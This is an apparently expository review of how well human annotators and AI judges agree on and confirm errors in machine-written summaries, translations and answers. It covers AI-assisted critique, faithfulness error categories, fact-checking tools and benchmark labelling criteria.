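The errors that two translators marked on a first pass overlapped little, with a character-level F1 of 0.31 to 0.35, although this score also drops somewhat when translators mark the same error with different boundaries. When translators reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted only 25% of them in Chinese to English and 21% in English to German, and added new marks equal to more than half the original number. Even translators who reviewed their own marks added 30% to 41% more and deleted about 10%. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from errors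 that one translator had overlooked but would accept on seeing them.

A second pass reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. When Riley and colleagues compared reviewed annotations from separate groups of translators, the agreement score had risen only to between 0.36 and 0.39. This is probably partly because two passes are still too few to find most of the errors, and partly because translators who start from different marks have different ideas of what counts as an error. Missed errors may also explain part of the low agreement on contradictions in SNaC, where annotators had to compare each segment of a summary with everything before it.

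### Showing people a proposed flaw

If people accept errors that they would not have found themselves, a machine that proposes errors should help them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), with models much weaker than today's. They trained a language model to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a longer passage. Paid labellers wrote down as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

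The labellers with help found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for the other group, and rated the summaries lower. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the biggest increase was in complaints that a summary left something out.

Reporting more flaws is not necessarily better, because people might accept whatever the model suggests. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some writers produce summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Labellers with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. The writers also judged whether the other criticisms of their summaries were valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from labellers with help and 73% from those without, so the model's suggestions seem to have helped labellers find more real flaws without making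 their reports noticeably less accurate.

The planted flaws are the stronger evidence, since somebody knew in advance what was wrong. The judgements of validity are weaker because each came from the person who wrote the summary. Even in the condition without help, the writers rejected more than a quarter of the reported flaws. Saunders and colleagues also say that some of the extra criticisms were trivial, and that labellers agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two criticisms was more helpful. Agreement was about the same for whole summaries, although the researchers had hoped that criticisms would be easier to judge.

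In *STORYSUMM*, people accepted some flaws that did not exist. The workers who saw GPT-4's proposals marked 65 summaries as unfaithful, and the researchers rejected 15 of these judgments. In one story, a woman called Margaret curses the narrator's father. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call the narrator a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed because Margaret had technically cursed only the father. But the narrator also suffers from the curse and says that Margaret "cursed me to this life". A worker who stopped at the line about the father could easily have accepted the proposal.

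Subbiah and colleagues also tried two other kinds of help on 33 of the summaries, and workers did worse with either kind than with no help. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries and the share of unfaithful ones that people label correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. Four workers without help scored 74%. Workers who first read a single critique by Claude scored 49%, and workers who read arguments for and against one possible error scored 63%. In the critique that the researchers print, Claude correctly identifies an error, then calls it minor and says the summary is otherwise consistent. Workers who trusted that verdict would have labelled the summary faithful. The sample is small, with only eight faithful summaries, but the critiques clearly did not have the effect that Saunders and colleagues reported.

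More recent experiments suggest that showing people evidence is safer than showing them a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this people saw, and focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure and often wrong.

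| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw only the quotations did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. Seeing the verdict and reasoning led many of them to accept its mistakes. After the same pool of people became better at checking facts, however, the quotations made no significant difference, and seeing the assistant's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

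Two studies from 2026 found somewhat different results on how well people catch a model's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that on difficult items, people who saw a model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People also did badly on these items without help, and one form of help did not significantly change their accuracy when the model was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people checked whether legal cases met the requirements for a judgment against a party who had not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. The legal task had a list of requirements to check, which may have made the mistakes easier to recognise.

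Suggestions can also raise agreement without making the standard any clearer. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave translators texts in which an AI system had already marked possible errors. The translators ended up with 1.6 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.5 when they started from unmarked text, and they agreed with each other more. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to everyone starting from the same suggestions. Translators who each kept most of the marks would have agreed for that reason alone. But they still looked for other errors. When the researchers planted a mistake that the system had left unmarked, translators with suggestions marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without.

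Researchers could measure how far a type of flaw can be confirmed by showing people other annotators' reports mixed with false ones and comparing how often people accept each kind. Riley and colleagues came close to this when they added false error marks to some of the texts. Translators deleted 71% to 82% of the false marks, but only 21% to 25% of a colleague's marks. A few translators kept the false marks far more often than the rest, and one left 79% of them unchanged.

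These false errors were easy to reject, because the researchers had placed them on random words and given them random categories. A better test would use plausible mistakes, like GPT-4's claim about the curse, and report the results for each type of flaw separately. To show that they can tell true reports from false ones, people would have to reject the false reports as well as accept the true ones.

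## Contradictions of a supplied source

A conflict between a summary and its source article can be verified about as conclusively as any error on the published lists. The checker has the article, and on an everyday topic any reader can compare the two. The checker doesn't need to find out whether the article is right. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a rubric under which a faithful summary keeps a document's central claim at its original strength, even if the claim is false, so a summary that corrects the claim without saying so fails.

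### Wrong relation, wrong entity, wrong circumstance

Pagnoni and colleagues sort these conflicts by which part of the statement is wrong. They treat a statement as a frame made up of a predicate (usually a verb), the main participants, and details such as time and place. In their example passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and scientists doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready within the year.

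| FRANK category | Part at fault | Claim that conflicts with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Relation error | The predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 |
| Entity error | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance error | Time, place, manner or similar | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 |

An entity error can also swap the roles of two entities, as when a summary turns the victim of an attack into the attacker. FRANK's coreference and link errors involve the connections between statements, so they are closer to coherence errors.

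### From a sentence to a verdict

To check the claim about 2014, a reader has to isolate it, find the source passage about the same event, and decide whether the two agree.

Isolating the claim matters because people who judge a whole summary at once often accept one that contains a single mistake. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections in which each summary has one human label, and had five language models judge every sentence separately. In two of the collections, the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the lowest verdict, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

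Zhang and colleagues then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, from summaries that people had passed, and confirmed 61 as errors. They think people forgive an error when the rest of the summary is accurate. People may equally have overlooked the errors, but judging one sentence at a time would probably help either way.

Finding the relevant passage in the source is often the slow part of checking. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that this search took up most of their annotators' time, so they built a tool that highlights the likely passages when an annotator selects a sentence. Someone who reports a contradiction can quote the passage to save the next checker the search, but there is no passage to quote when the article never mentions the claim.

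A statement contradicts the source only if the two can't both be true. A vaccine can receive its first approval only once, so 2014 and 2019 can't both be the year. Checkers sometimes report a contradiction when both statements could be true. In an example from *LEMON* (2026), an article mentions the musician B.B. King's 30 Grammy nominations, and a summary calls him a "15-time Grammy winner". A language model labelled this a conflict, and the paper endorses the label. But a musician with 30 nominations could have won 15 times, so a checker can report only that the article doesn't support the number.

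People agree closely when they can compare a claim directly with the evidence. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers from 17 language models with verified reference answers, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. In *LongNovel* (2026), annotators worked with pairs of summaries of novels, one with an error and one without. Kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for wrong numbers and relations. *LongNovel* also filtered out ambiguous and subjective cases, so its scores measure agreement only on clear conflicts and don't show how many conflicts are clear.

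Comparing a single claim with the source gives a verdict, but when several annotators judge a whole summary, their judgments also have to be combined. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used collections with different rules for this. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts give it the top score, while in QAGS-C, a sentence passes if two of three experts accept it.

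### Agreement that a sentence is wrong, and on how it is wrong

FRANK shows how well ordinary annotators identify errors when they have to find the relevant source passage themselves. Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from each of two news collections. They used summaries from five systems for the first collection and from four for the second, which gave 2,250 summaries and 4,942 sentences. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each sentence and chose a type for any error. The workers had to score above 85% on a qualifying test, and the researchers kept testing them with artificial errors.

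| Comparison | Kappa | Average share of workers who chose the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence factual? | 0.58 | 91% |
| Which type of error is it? (sentences that all three workers rejected) | 0.39 | 73.9% |
| Majority label against one expert | 0.86 | – |

People agree more readily that a sentence is wrong than on the type of error it contains. The first two rows are not perfectly comparable, since workers had two options for the first question and eight for the second. But the score for error type covers only sentences that all three workers had rejected, which should be the clearest errors in the collection.

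Some of the disagreement about types probably arises even when workers agree on the facts. A sentence may contain two errors, and each worker may report a different one. A single error can also fit two types, as the wrong score in van Miltenburg's match report does. Pagnoni's example of an entity error fits the passage if we replace "COVID-19" with "Ebola". It also fits if we change "approved" to "had not approved", which would make it a relation error.

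The match with the expert suggests that a majority vote can settle whether a sentence is factual more reliably than the 0.58 implies, because it cancels many individual mistakes. An earlier study found agreement of only 0.65 between three crowd workers and experts, and at most 0.74 with more than nine workers. Pagnoni and colleagues credit their error types with making the decision more objective. But they also trained their workers and had them judge single sentences, and any of these three differences could explain the improvement.

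The 0.86 comes from one expert and 201 sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues describe the sample as 20 summaries, but they presumably mean every system's summary of 20 articles, since 20 summaries of this length would contain only about 40 sentences.

### Error rates in newer summaries

The systems in FRANK date from 2015 to 2020, and 60% of their summaries contained at least one factual error. Newer models do much better, although the best human-labelled figures are more than a year old. Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by a range of models. They found 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) used an automatic judge, which produced rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

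The improvement from FRANK's 60% to GPT-5's 6% is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of summaries and the second is a share of sentences. The summaries Ding and colleagues studied average about five sentences. If errors fell at random, a 6% error rate per sentence would put at least one error in roughly a quarter of summaries that long. The true share is lower if errors cluster in the same summaries.

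Contradictions are the easiest errors to verify, but newer summarizers seldom produce them. Across all the models, about 15% of sentences were unfaithful. About 12% contained claims that neither the article nor outside knowledge supported, and the remaining 3% or so contradicted the article.

### Separating the faulty part from the evidence against it

FRANK puts two kinds of label in a single list. "Entity error" describes which part of a statement is wrong, while "out of article" means that the source lacks the information. A statement could easily deserve both labels.

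Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, asked the questions separately. They labelled 1,340 sentences from summaries of everyday chats and meetings. One label identifies the part that is wrong, much as in FRANK. For wrong relations, entities and circumstances, a second label marks the error as intrinsic if the wrong words come from the dialogue and extrinsic if they do not. Other researchers often use "intrinsic" for claims that the source contradicts and "extrinsic" for claims that it does not contain.

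The two definitions can give different answers. In one dialogue, Lucas is waiting at an airport and asks Vanessa where she is. She is trying to replace her ticket. He phones the airport and learns of a flight.

| Claim in a summary | Part at fault | Label | Does the dialogue rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa is waiting at the airport | Entity | Intrinsic | In effect, since Lucas is there and asks where she is |
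| Lucas has emailed the airport | Relation | Extrinsic | Not strictly, since he could have phoned and emailed |
| Lucas is waiting at the train station | Circumstance | Extrinsic | Yes, on any ordinary reading |

The last claim is labelled extrinsic only because nobody in the dialogue mentions a train station, yet it clearly contradicts the dialogue. A checker therefore can't use this label to identify which errors the source refutes.

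Twelve postgraduate students, working in six pairs, annotated the summaries after a trial on Mechanical Turk produced nothing useful. Agreement on whether a sentence had an error ranged from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.59 across the pairs. Agreement on the type of error was lower in every pair, ranging from 0.25 to 0.44, which matches the pattern in FRANK. The pairs then discussed their differences with one of the researchers and agreed on 99.7% of the sentences. The intrinsic and extrinsic labels have no comparable score because that researcher assigned them afterwards from the pairs' marks and notes.

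Ding and colleagues define the second dimension by logic instead of wording. Let *D* be the document, *E* everything else known about the world, and *s* the sentence. The symbol ⊨ means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

- A sentence is *contradicting* if $D \vDash \neg s$.
- It is *out-dependent* if $D \nvDash s$ but $E \cup D \vDash s$, so the document supports it only with the help of outside knowledge.
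- It is *fabricated* if *D* implies neither *s* nor ¬*s*, and $E \cup D \nvDash s$.

By these definitions, the claim about the train station is a contradiction. The claim about B.B. King's Grammys is out-dependent if he did win 15, and fabricated if nothing outside the article supports it.

### Paraphrase, inference and interpretation

The logical definitions are exact, but readers still have to decide what a document implies. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) lists 16 reasons why competent readers might disagree about this. Several involve paraphrase. For example, if an article describes a "converted trawler" and the summary calls it a "fishing boat", the summary is right only if the boat is still used for fishing.

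In other cases, whether a summary contradicts its source depends on how a sentence is parsed. One summary reports remarks by Angela Merkel that came "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after his comments on climate change. Koupaee and colleagues consider only one of these readings faithful to the article.

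A summary is harder to check when it draws a reasonable conclusion that the source doesn't state. In an invented example, an article announces a street festival on 2 and 3 February, and the summary warns that some streets will be closed on those days. Koupaee and colleagues call this ambiguous because a checker won't find the closures in the article. In a second example, a school board gives its music department another $500,000, and the summary reports that the board will invest more in music education. This also requires a small inference, but they count it as clear. The difference seems to depend on how obvious the inference feels to the reader.

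An evaluator can remove much of this doubt by setting a rule for which inferences count as supported. Pagnoni and colleagues accept anything a reader can deduce from the article, which might well include the closed streets. *AgenticSum* (2026), which covers summaries of medical records, treats any statement that requires inference or medical knowledge as unsupported. This is sensible when a plausible guess about a patient could do harm, but it would also reject the summary about music education.

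Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists look for ambiguity in 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 (17%) were ultimately labelled ambiguous. The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.40 at first and reached 0.73 only after two experts had reviewed the labels. Ambiguous cases can change the results of an evaluation. When Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous examples from their collection and corrected wrong labels, MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, fell from second to fifth place among nine.

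A reader's background knowledge also affects whether a claim seems supported. One article in the collection that Ding and colleagues labelled mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will see this as a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers will see an unsupported claim. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference when people judged whether passages from cybersecurity reports supported sentences in summaries. Cybersecurity experts chose "full support" more often than general analysts did.

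FaithBench, a 2025 collection of machine-written summaries, has two labels for cases like these. Content is "benign" if the source doesn't support it but common sense, logic or general knowledge does, and a reader would accept it. It is "questionable" if, in the definition that Ding and colleagues quote, "classification may differ depending on whom you ask". Agreement between annotators was 0.748 without these middle labels and 0.58 with them. Agreement usually falls when annotators have to make finer distinctions. The definition of "questionable" makes agreement harder still, because annotators have to guess what other people would think.

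Ding and colleagues relabelled several of FaithBench's sentences, and not every change is convincing. One article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", but the summary says the warnings were about Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all rejected the summary's sentence, while Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" could have more than one meaning. Since Turkey made the claim, "its airspace" most naturally means Turkey's, so the original annotators were probably right.

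Many disputed labels turn out to be wrong on a second look. Atasoy and colleagues re-examined 141 summaries from QAGS-C and SummEval on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. Two of the researchers judged each summary independently, using the models' reasons and marked spans. They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. Where both models opposed the original label, the final verdict matched the models' judgment in 71% of QAGS-C cases and 87% of SummEval cases. The researchers could also see the models' conclusions, which may have swayed them.

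Language models also differ in how strictly they check claims against a source. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to check whether YouTube videos supported the claims that cited them. GPT-5.2 rejected between 12.2% and 18.7% of the claims, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected between 3.7% and 6.5%. GPT-5.2 classified most of the claims it rejected as overstated. All three models found few outright contradictions.

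Most of this doubt is about whether a source supports a claim, and much less is about whether it contradicts the claim. Ding and colleagues classed about 9% of sentences as out-dependent and fewer than 1% as ambiguous. A reader who knows nothing about golf may say that the article doesn't mention six Masters wins, but would have no reason to say that it contradicts them. An annotator who reports a contradiction and quotes the passage that rules out the claim therefore leaves other readers much less to dispute than one who reports only that the source doesn't support the claim.

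## Unsupported additions and false claims about the world

The data behind a basketball match report may record only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home. If the report says the game was in Memphis, it adds the city, though it is almost certainly right. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, use this example to explain why they judge match reports by what happened in the world and not by what the data contain. Teams occasionally play home games elsewhere, and they count the city as an error only in those cases. They still want systems to make such guesses, because likely inferences are much of what makes a written report useful.

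Other researchers count every addition as an error. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, told annotators to mark any words that matched nothing in the input. The annotators found 306 such additions among 622 errors in 450 short texts. They didn't have to check whether an addition was true, so the count doesn't show how many were false.

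Any reader can confirm that a claim is missing from a source by reading the source, but confirming that the claim is false requires evidence from elsewhere, which may be out of date or may not exist.

### Two criteria for the same answer

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express this difference as two formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They study benchmarks that supply a question and a short reference answer. Let *a* be a model's answer, *c* any claim in it, and *R* the reference. Each formula gives 1 if the answer contains an error and 0 otherwise.

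$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a): R\nvDash c\right]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a): R\vDash\neg c\ \lor\ (\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\text{true}(c))\right]$$

An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't support. It fails the correctness criterion only if it conflicts with the reference or makes a false specific claim, such as a wrong date or name.

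Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris".

| Answer | Faithfulness criterion | Correctness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | No error | No error |
| Lyon | Error | Error |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Error | Error |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | Error | No error |

The faithfulness and correctness criteria give different results only in the last row. That answer contains two claims, that the capital is Paris and that Paris lies on the Seine. The reference supports the first claim but neither supports nor rules out the second, so the answer fails the faithfulness criterion. It passes the correctness criterion because Paris does lie on the Seine.

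The correctness criterion depends partly on the reference, so an answer that contradicts the reference counts as wrong even if the reference is mistaken. The criterion also has no third value for a specific claim that nobody can confirm or refute, and it ignores vague claims, so "I am not sure" contains no error. One of Valjakka and colleagues' examples is less clear than they suggest. They accept "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" as the colour of a clear sky because the extra detail is "verifiably correct". But people use "cerulean" for several blues, so this looks more like the dispute over whether uranium is rare.

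To measure how much the choice of criterion matters, the researchers took 300 questions from three public collections and had three small open models answer each one. An annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness criterion, checking the reference first and searching the web when it was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81.

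The researchers then asked several language models to label the same answers, with instructions based on one criterion or the other. The table gives each judge's agreement with the first annotator, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Faithfulness instructions | Correctness instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 | 0.77 |
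| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, while the annotator rejected 153. Mistral-7B wrote longer answers, which probably contained more details that a short reference lacks. In a separate test, removing the extra details from a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly rejected under the faithfulness instructions from 53% to 23%. The correctness instructions were also longer and more structured, but varying the structure separately with GPT-5-mini made no detectable difference.

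GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the faithfulness instructions, which were to count any unsupported claim as an error and to use no outside knowledge, so its results don't show that it is a poor judge. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instructions but apparently accepted many unsupported details that were true. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differ, and they had no human labels based on the faithfulness criterion, so we can't tell which model applied it better. Their results show that the "error rate" for the same 300 answers can be 51% or 99% depending on a rule that many benchmarks don't state.

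### How to check a text against the world

Faithfulness to a short reference is easy to test, but a long answer about the world contains many claims and comes with no reference. The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, each of which states one thing. Replace pronouns with names and restore missing dates, so that a checker can understand each claim alone.
2. Drop anything that cannot be true or false, such as an opinion.
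3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark built from rumours that circulated on social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered that there is normally a fee and gave the number to call. These are separate claims, and a web page stating that users pay nothing refutes the first. The benchmark has 1,913 claims from 170 answers. Three professional annotators checked each claim, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim.

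Mistakes can enter at the first step, when a program splits the text into claims. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a program that took a sentence about melatonin reducing the side effects of chemotherapy in "some studies" and turned it into a general link between melatonin and fewer side effects. The program also sometimes dropped the size of an effect. If a checker rejects the broader claim, the error they have found was not in the original text.

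The best-known early tools for this kind of check are FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). FActScore checked biographies and reported the share of claims that a trusted source supported. SAFE searched the web and covered other subjects. It also rewrote vague references and discarded irrelevant claims. VeriScore's developers thought this filter removed too many checkable claims, so their tool skips it and extracts only claims that it classifies as verifiable.

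Later tools mainly try to search more efficiently. FIRE (2025) stops searching once it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore (2025) extracts and checks claims in batches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse what it finds. The paper compares this model with the older tools on human-labelled texts.

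| Checker | Unsupported claims it passed | Average searches per text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| FIRE | 48% | 38 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 0 |

Even the best of these checkers passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without searching, but on a second collection it passed 69%, while EAVer passed 42%. Both collections use only the labels "supported" and "unsupported", which don't distinguish a claim that the evidence refutes from one with no evidence either way.

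Niwa and colleagues tested finding evidence separately from judging it. When they gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 a long extract from the right web page, each model chose the same label as the annotators for about three quarters of the claims. The models scored almost the same when they had to pick the relevant page from up to ten candidates. So for these two models, the hard part was apparently deciding what the evidence showed. However, the test made the search easy, since the right passage was always among the candidates. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

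Sonnet 5 was also less accurate on the claims that mattered most. It correctly labelled 67% of claims that answered the question directly and 77% of those that only gave background. All six models tested showed a gap in this direction, although for three of them it could be due to chance.

A model can raise its score from such a tool by adding true but irrelevant facts, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model using five published methods intended to make it more accurate. When they removed irrelevant claims from the long answers, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. The scores also depended on which evidence was searched and which model did the judging. Each of these choices changed the results more than any of the methods did.

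### Agreement between people who check facts

Fact-checkers agree well when they are given the evidence, as do people who compare a summary with its source. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims, each with the passage used to decide the original label. Both chose the original label for 94% of the claims.

Thomson and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind that comes close to measuring directly whether people can confirm a reported error. Three annotators had marked errors in 90 machine-written basketball reports, and the researchers kept those that at least two had found. For 796 of these errors, the annotators had not all marked the same words or chosen the same type. Four people then judged whether each was really an error. All four confirmed 88%, and three of the four confirmed another 7%. They also judged whether others might disagree, and for 88% of the errors all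 four said no. Three of the four had made some of the original marks, which may have raised these figures. Still, a wrong score in a basketball report looks about as easy to confirm as a contradiction of a source.

Political claims are much harder to verify. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims from AI answers about the news. The specialists could search for evidence and knew when the model had written each answer, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.39. Alpha was 0.72 when experts in the same project judged whether answers were politically neutral, which most people would expect to be the more subjective question. For neutrality, the experts had a detailed flowchart with different rules for different kinds of question.

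The specialists also explained their verdicts, and Wilde and colleagues found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists can read the same speeches and differ on whether the evidence covers most states, or whether a government that asks for reform has said anything about legitimacy. They had instructions to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, which leaves room to disagree about what counts as clear.

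The researchers also built an AI judge, which rejected many claims that the specialists had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained, which a strict reader will call false but a lenient one may call a slight exaggeration.

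### Claims that nobody could settle

In the Japanese benchmark, annotators reached no verdict on 38% of the claims. They found too little information to judge 29% and considered another 9% impossible to evaluate, usually because these were opinions or remarks about the answer itself. Empty search results explain almost none of the missing verdicts, since all but two of the 1,913 claims had at least one candidate page.

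Some of these claims could probably have been checked by other means. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 approved web domains, left out PDF files, and showed annotators no more than ten pages per claim. When only one of the three annotators found evidence, they based the label on that evidence. This is sensible, because a failed search is weak evidence that nothing exists, but it also means that one annotator who misreads a page can override the other two.

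Vague words are harder to deal with than missing pages. The annotators in the basketball study disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Looking the word up wouldn't have settled this, since one sports website gives three positions and Wikipedia gives two. Thomson and colleagues tried a glossary, but annotators who thought they knew the word didn't always consult it.

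Conflicting sources make a claim hard to verify even when its wording is clear. Niwa and colleagues took a majority vote when annotators found evidence on both sides. Wilde and colleagues told their specialists to label a claim true if there was legitimate disagreement. Both rules produce a label, but neither establishes which source is right. A list of approved sources helps somewhat, because it stops one checker from relying on a ministry and another on an anonymous blog.

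Claims about facts that change are easier to verify if the evaluator fixes a date. Niwa and colleagues classed 46% of their questions as having answers that can change, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. They recorded the day they collected the evidence for each claim, and the claim's label holds for that day.

Thomson and colleagues label a claim "not checkable" if no public record exists for it or if checking it would take too long. A claim about a player's ambitions usually has no public record, so this report classes it as undetermined. The claim that a player is "averaging 19 points on the season so far" is also labelled "not checkable", because checking it would take too long, but this report classes it as open to a decisive check because the player's scores can be added up.

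The time limit also makes the label depend on how clever the annotator is. Thomson and colleagues asked annotators to look back no further than five games. Suppose a report states that a team has won four of its last eight. An annotator who sees that the team lost the last five can reject the claim without looking further, because the team can have won at most three of the eight. Another annotator may stop at the fifth game and mark the claim "not checkable". Annotators' disagreements about the type of an error often involved this label.

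An uncheckable claim may still be true. Thomson and colleagues found an average of 3.25 such statements in each report by a human journalist, but only about one in each machine-written report. The journalists could draw on what they had seen and on their knowledge of earlier seasons. The systems, which date from 2017 to 2020, had no such information, and their uncheckable statements were almost always false. A current model that can search the web can draw on outside information, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that its uncheckable statements are inventions.

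Schmidtová and colleagues use nearly the same words differently in their study of hotel advertisements, where "non-checkable" means that the hotel's description doesn't contain the information and "incorrect" means that the description contradicts it. Crowd workers marked non-checkable content in 20% of the texts and incorrect content in 7%, although many of their marks were wrong. A non-checkable claim in this sense may be easy to check, for example by calling the hotel, because the label means only that the source doesn't support the claim. The basketball label means that the annotator could not find out whether the claim was true.

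### Errors that the reader happens to know about

Some evaluations ask annotators to judge facts without looking anything up. In the SCARECROW framework, Dou and colleagues define an "encyclopedic" error as a statement that the annotator knows to be wrong, such as one that calls Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan. Annotators use the "Needs Google" label for claims they would have to look up, such as one that names a Dr. Michael Fanning as the director of a mental health foundation.

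The same false sentence can therefore get either label, or none, depending on who reads it. A reader who follows politics will mark the sentence about Trudeau as an encyclopedic error, and someone who has never heard of him may mark it as "Needs Google".

Ten workers read each paragraph, and they seldom agreed on encyclopedic errors. Of the words that any worker marked as part of one, only 12% were also marked that way by at least one other worker. Dou and colleagues also compared each worker with the other nine, and found that 22% of the words a worker marked as encyclopedic errors had the same mark from someone else. By this second measure, agreement was 78% for "Needs Google" and 17% for errors of common sense, the only type that scored lower than encyclopedic errors. Alpha for encyclopedic errors was 0.98, but Dou and colleagues warn that alpha can be deceptively high when almost all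 the text is unmarked.

Workers probably agreed so little on encyclopedic errors because they knew different things and couldn't look anything up. The low agreement doesn't mean that the errors are hard to confirm. Agreement on "Needs Google" is probably higher because people recognise an unfamiliar name more reliably than a false statement about it. The label also has little to do with falsehood. Workers used it most often on paragraphs by human journalists, which, like the basketball reports, tend to mention many specific people and events.

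### Whether a citation supports the sentence

When a claim about the world has a citation, the checker can start from the cited source. The simplest check, which anyone can do, is to open the link and see whether it leads to a real page. But a real page may be unrelated to the claim, so the checker also has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim. This second check tests faithfulness, with the cited page as the source.

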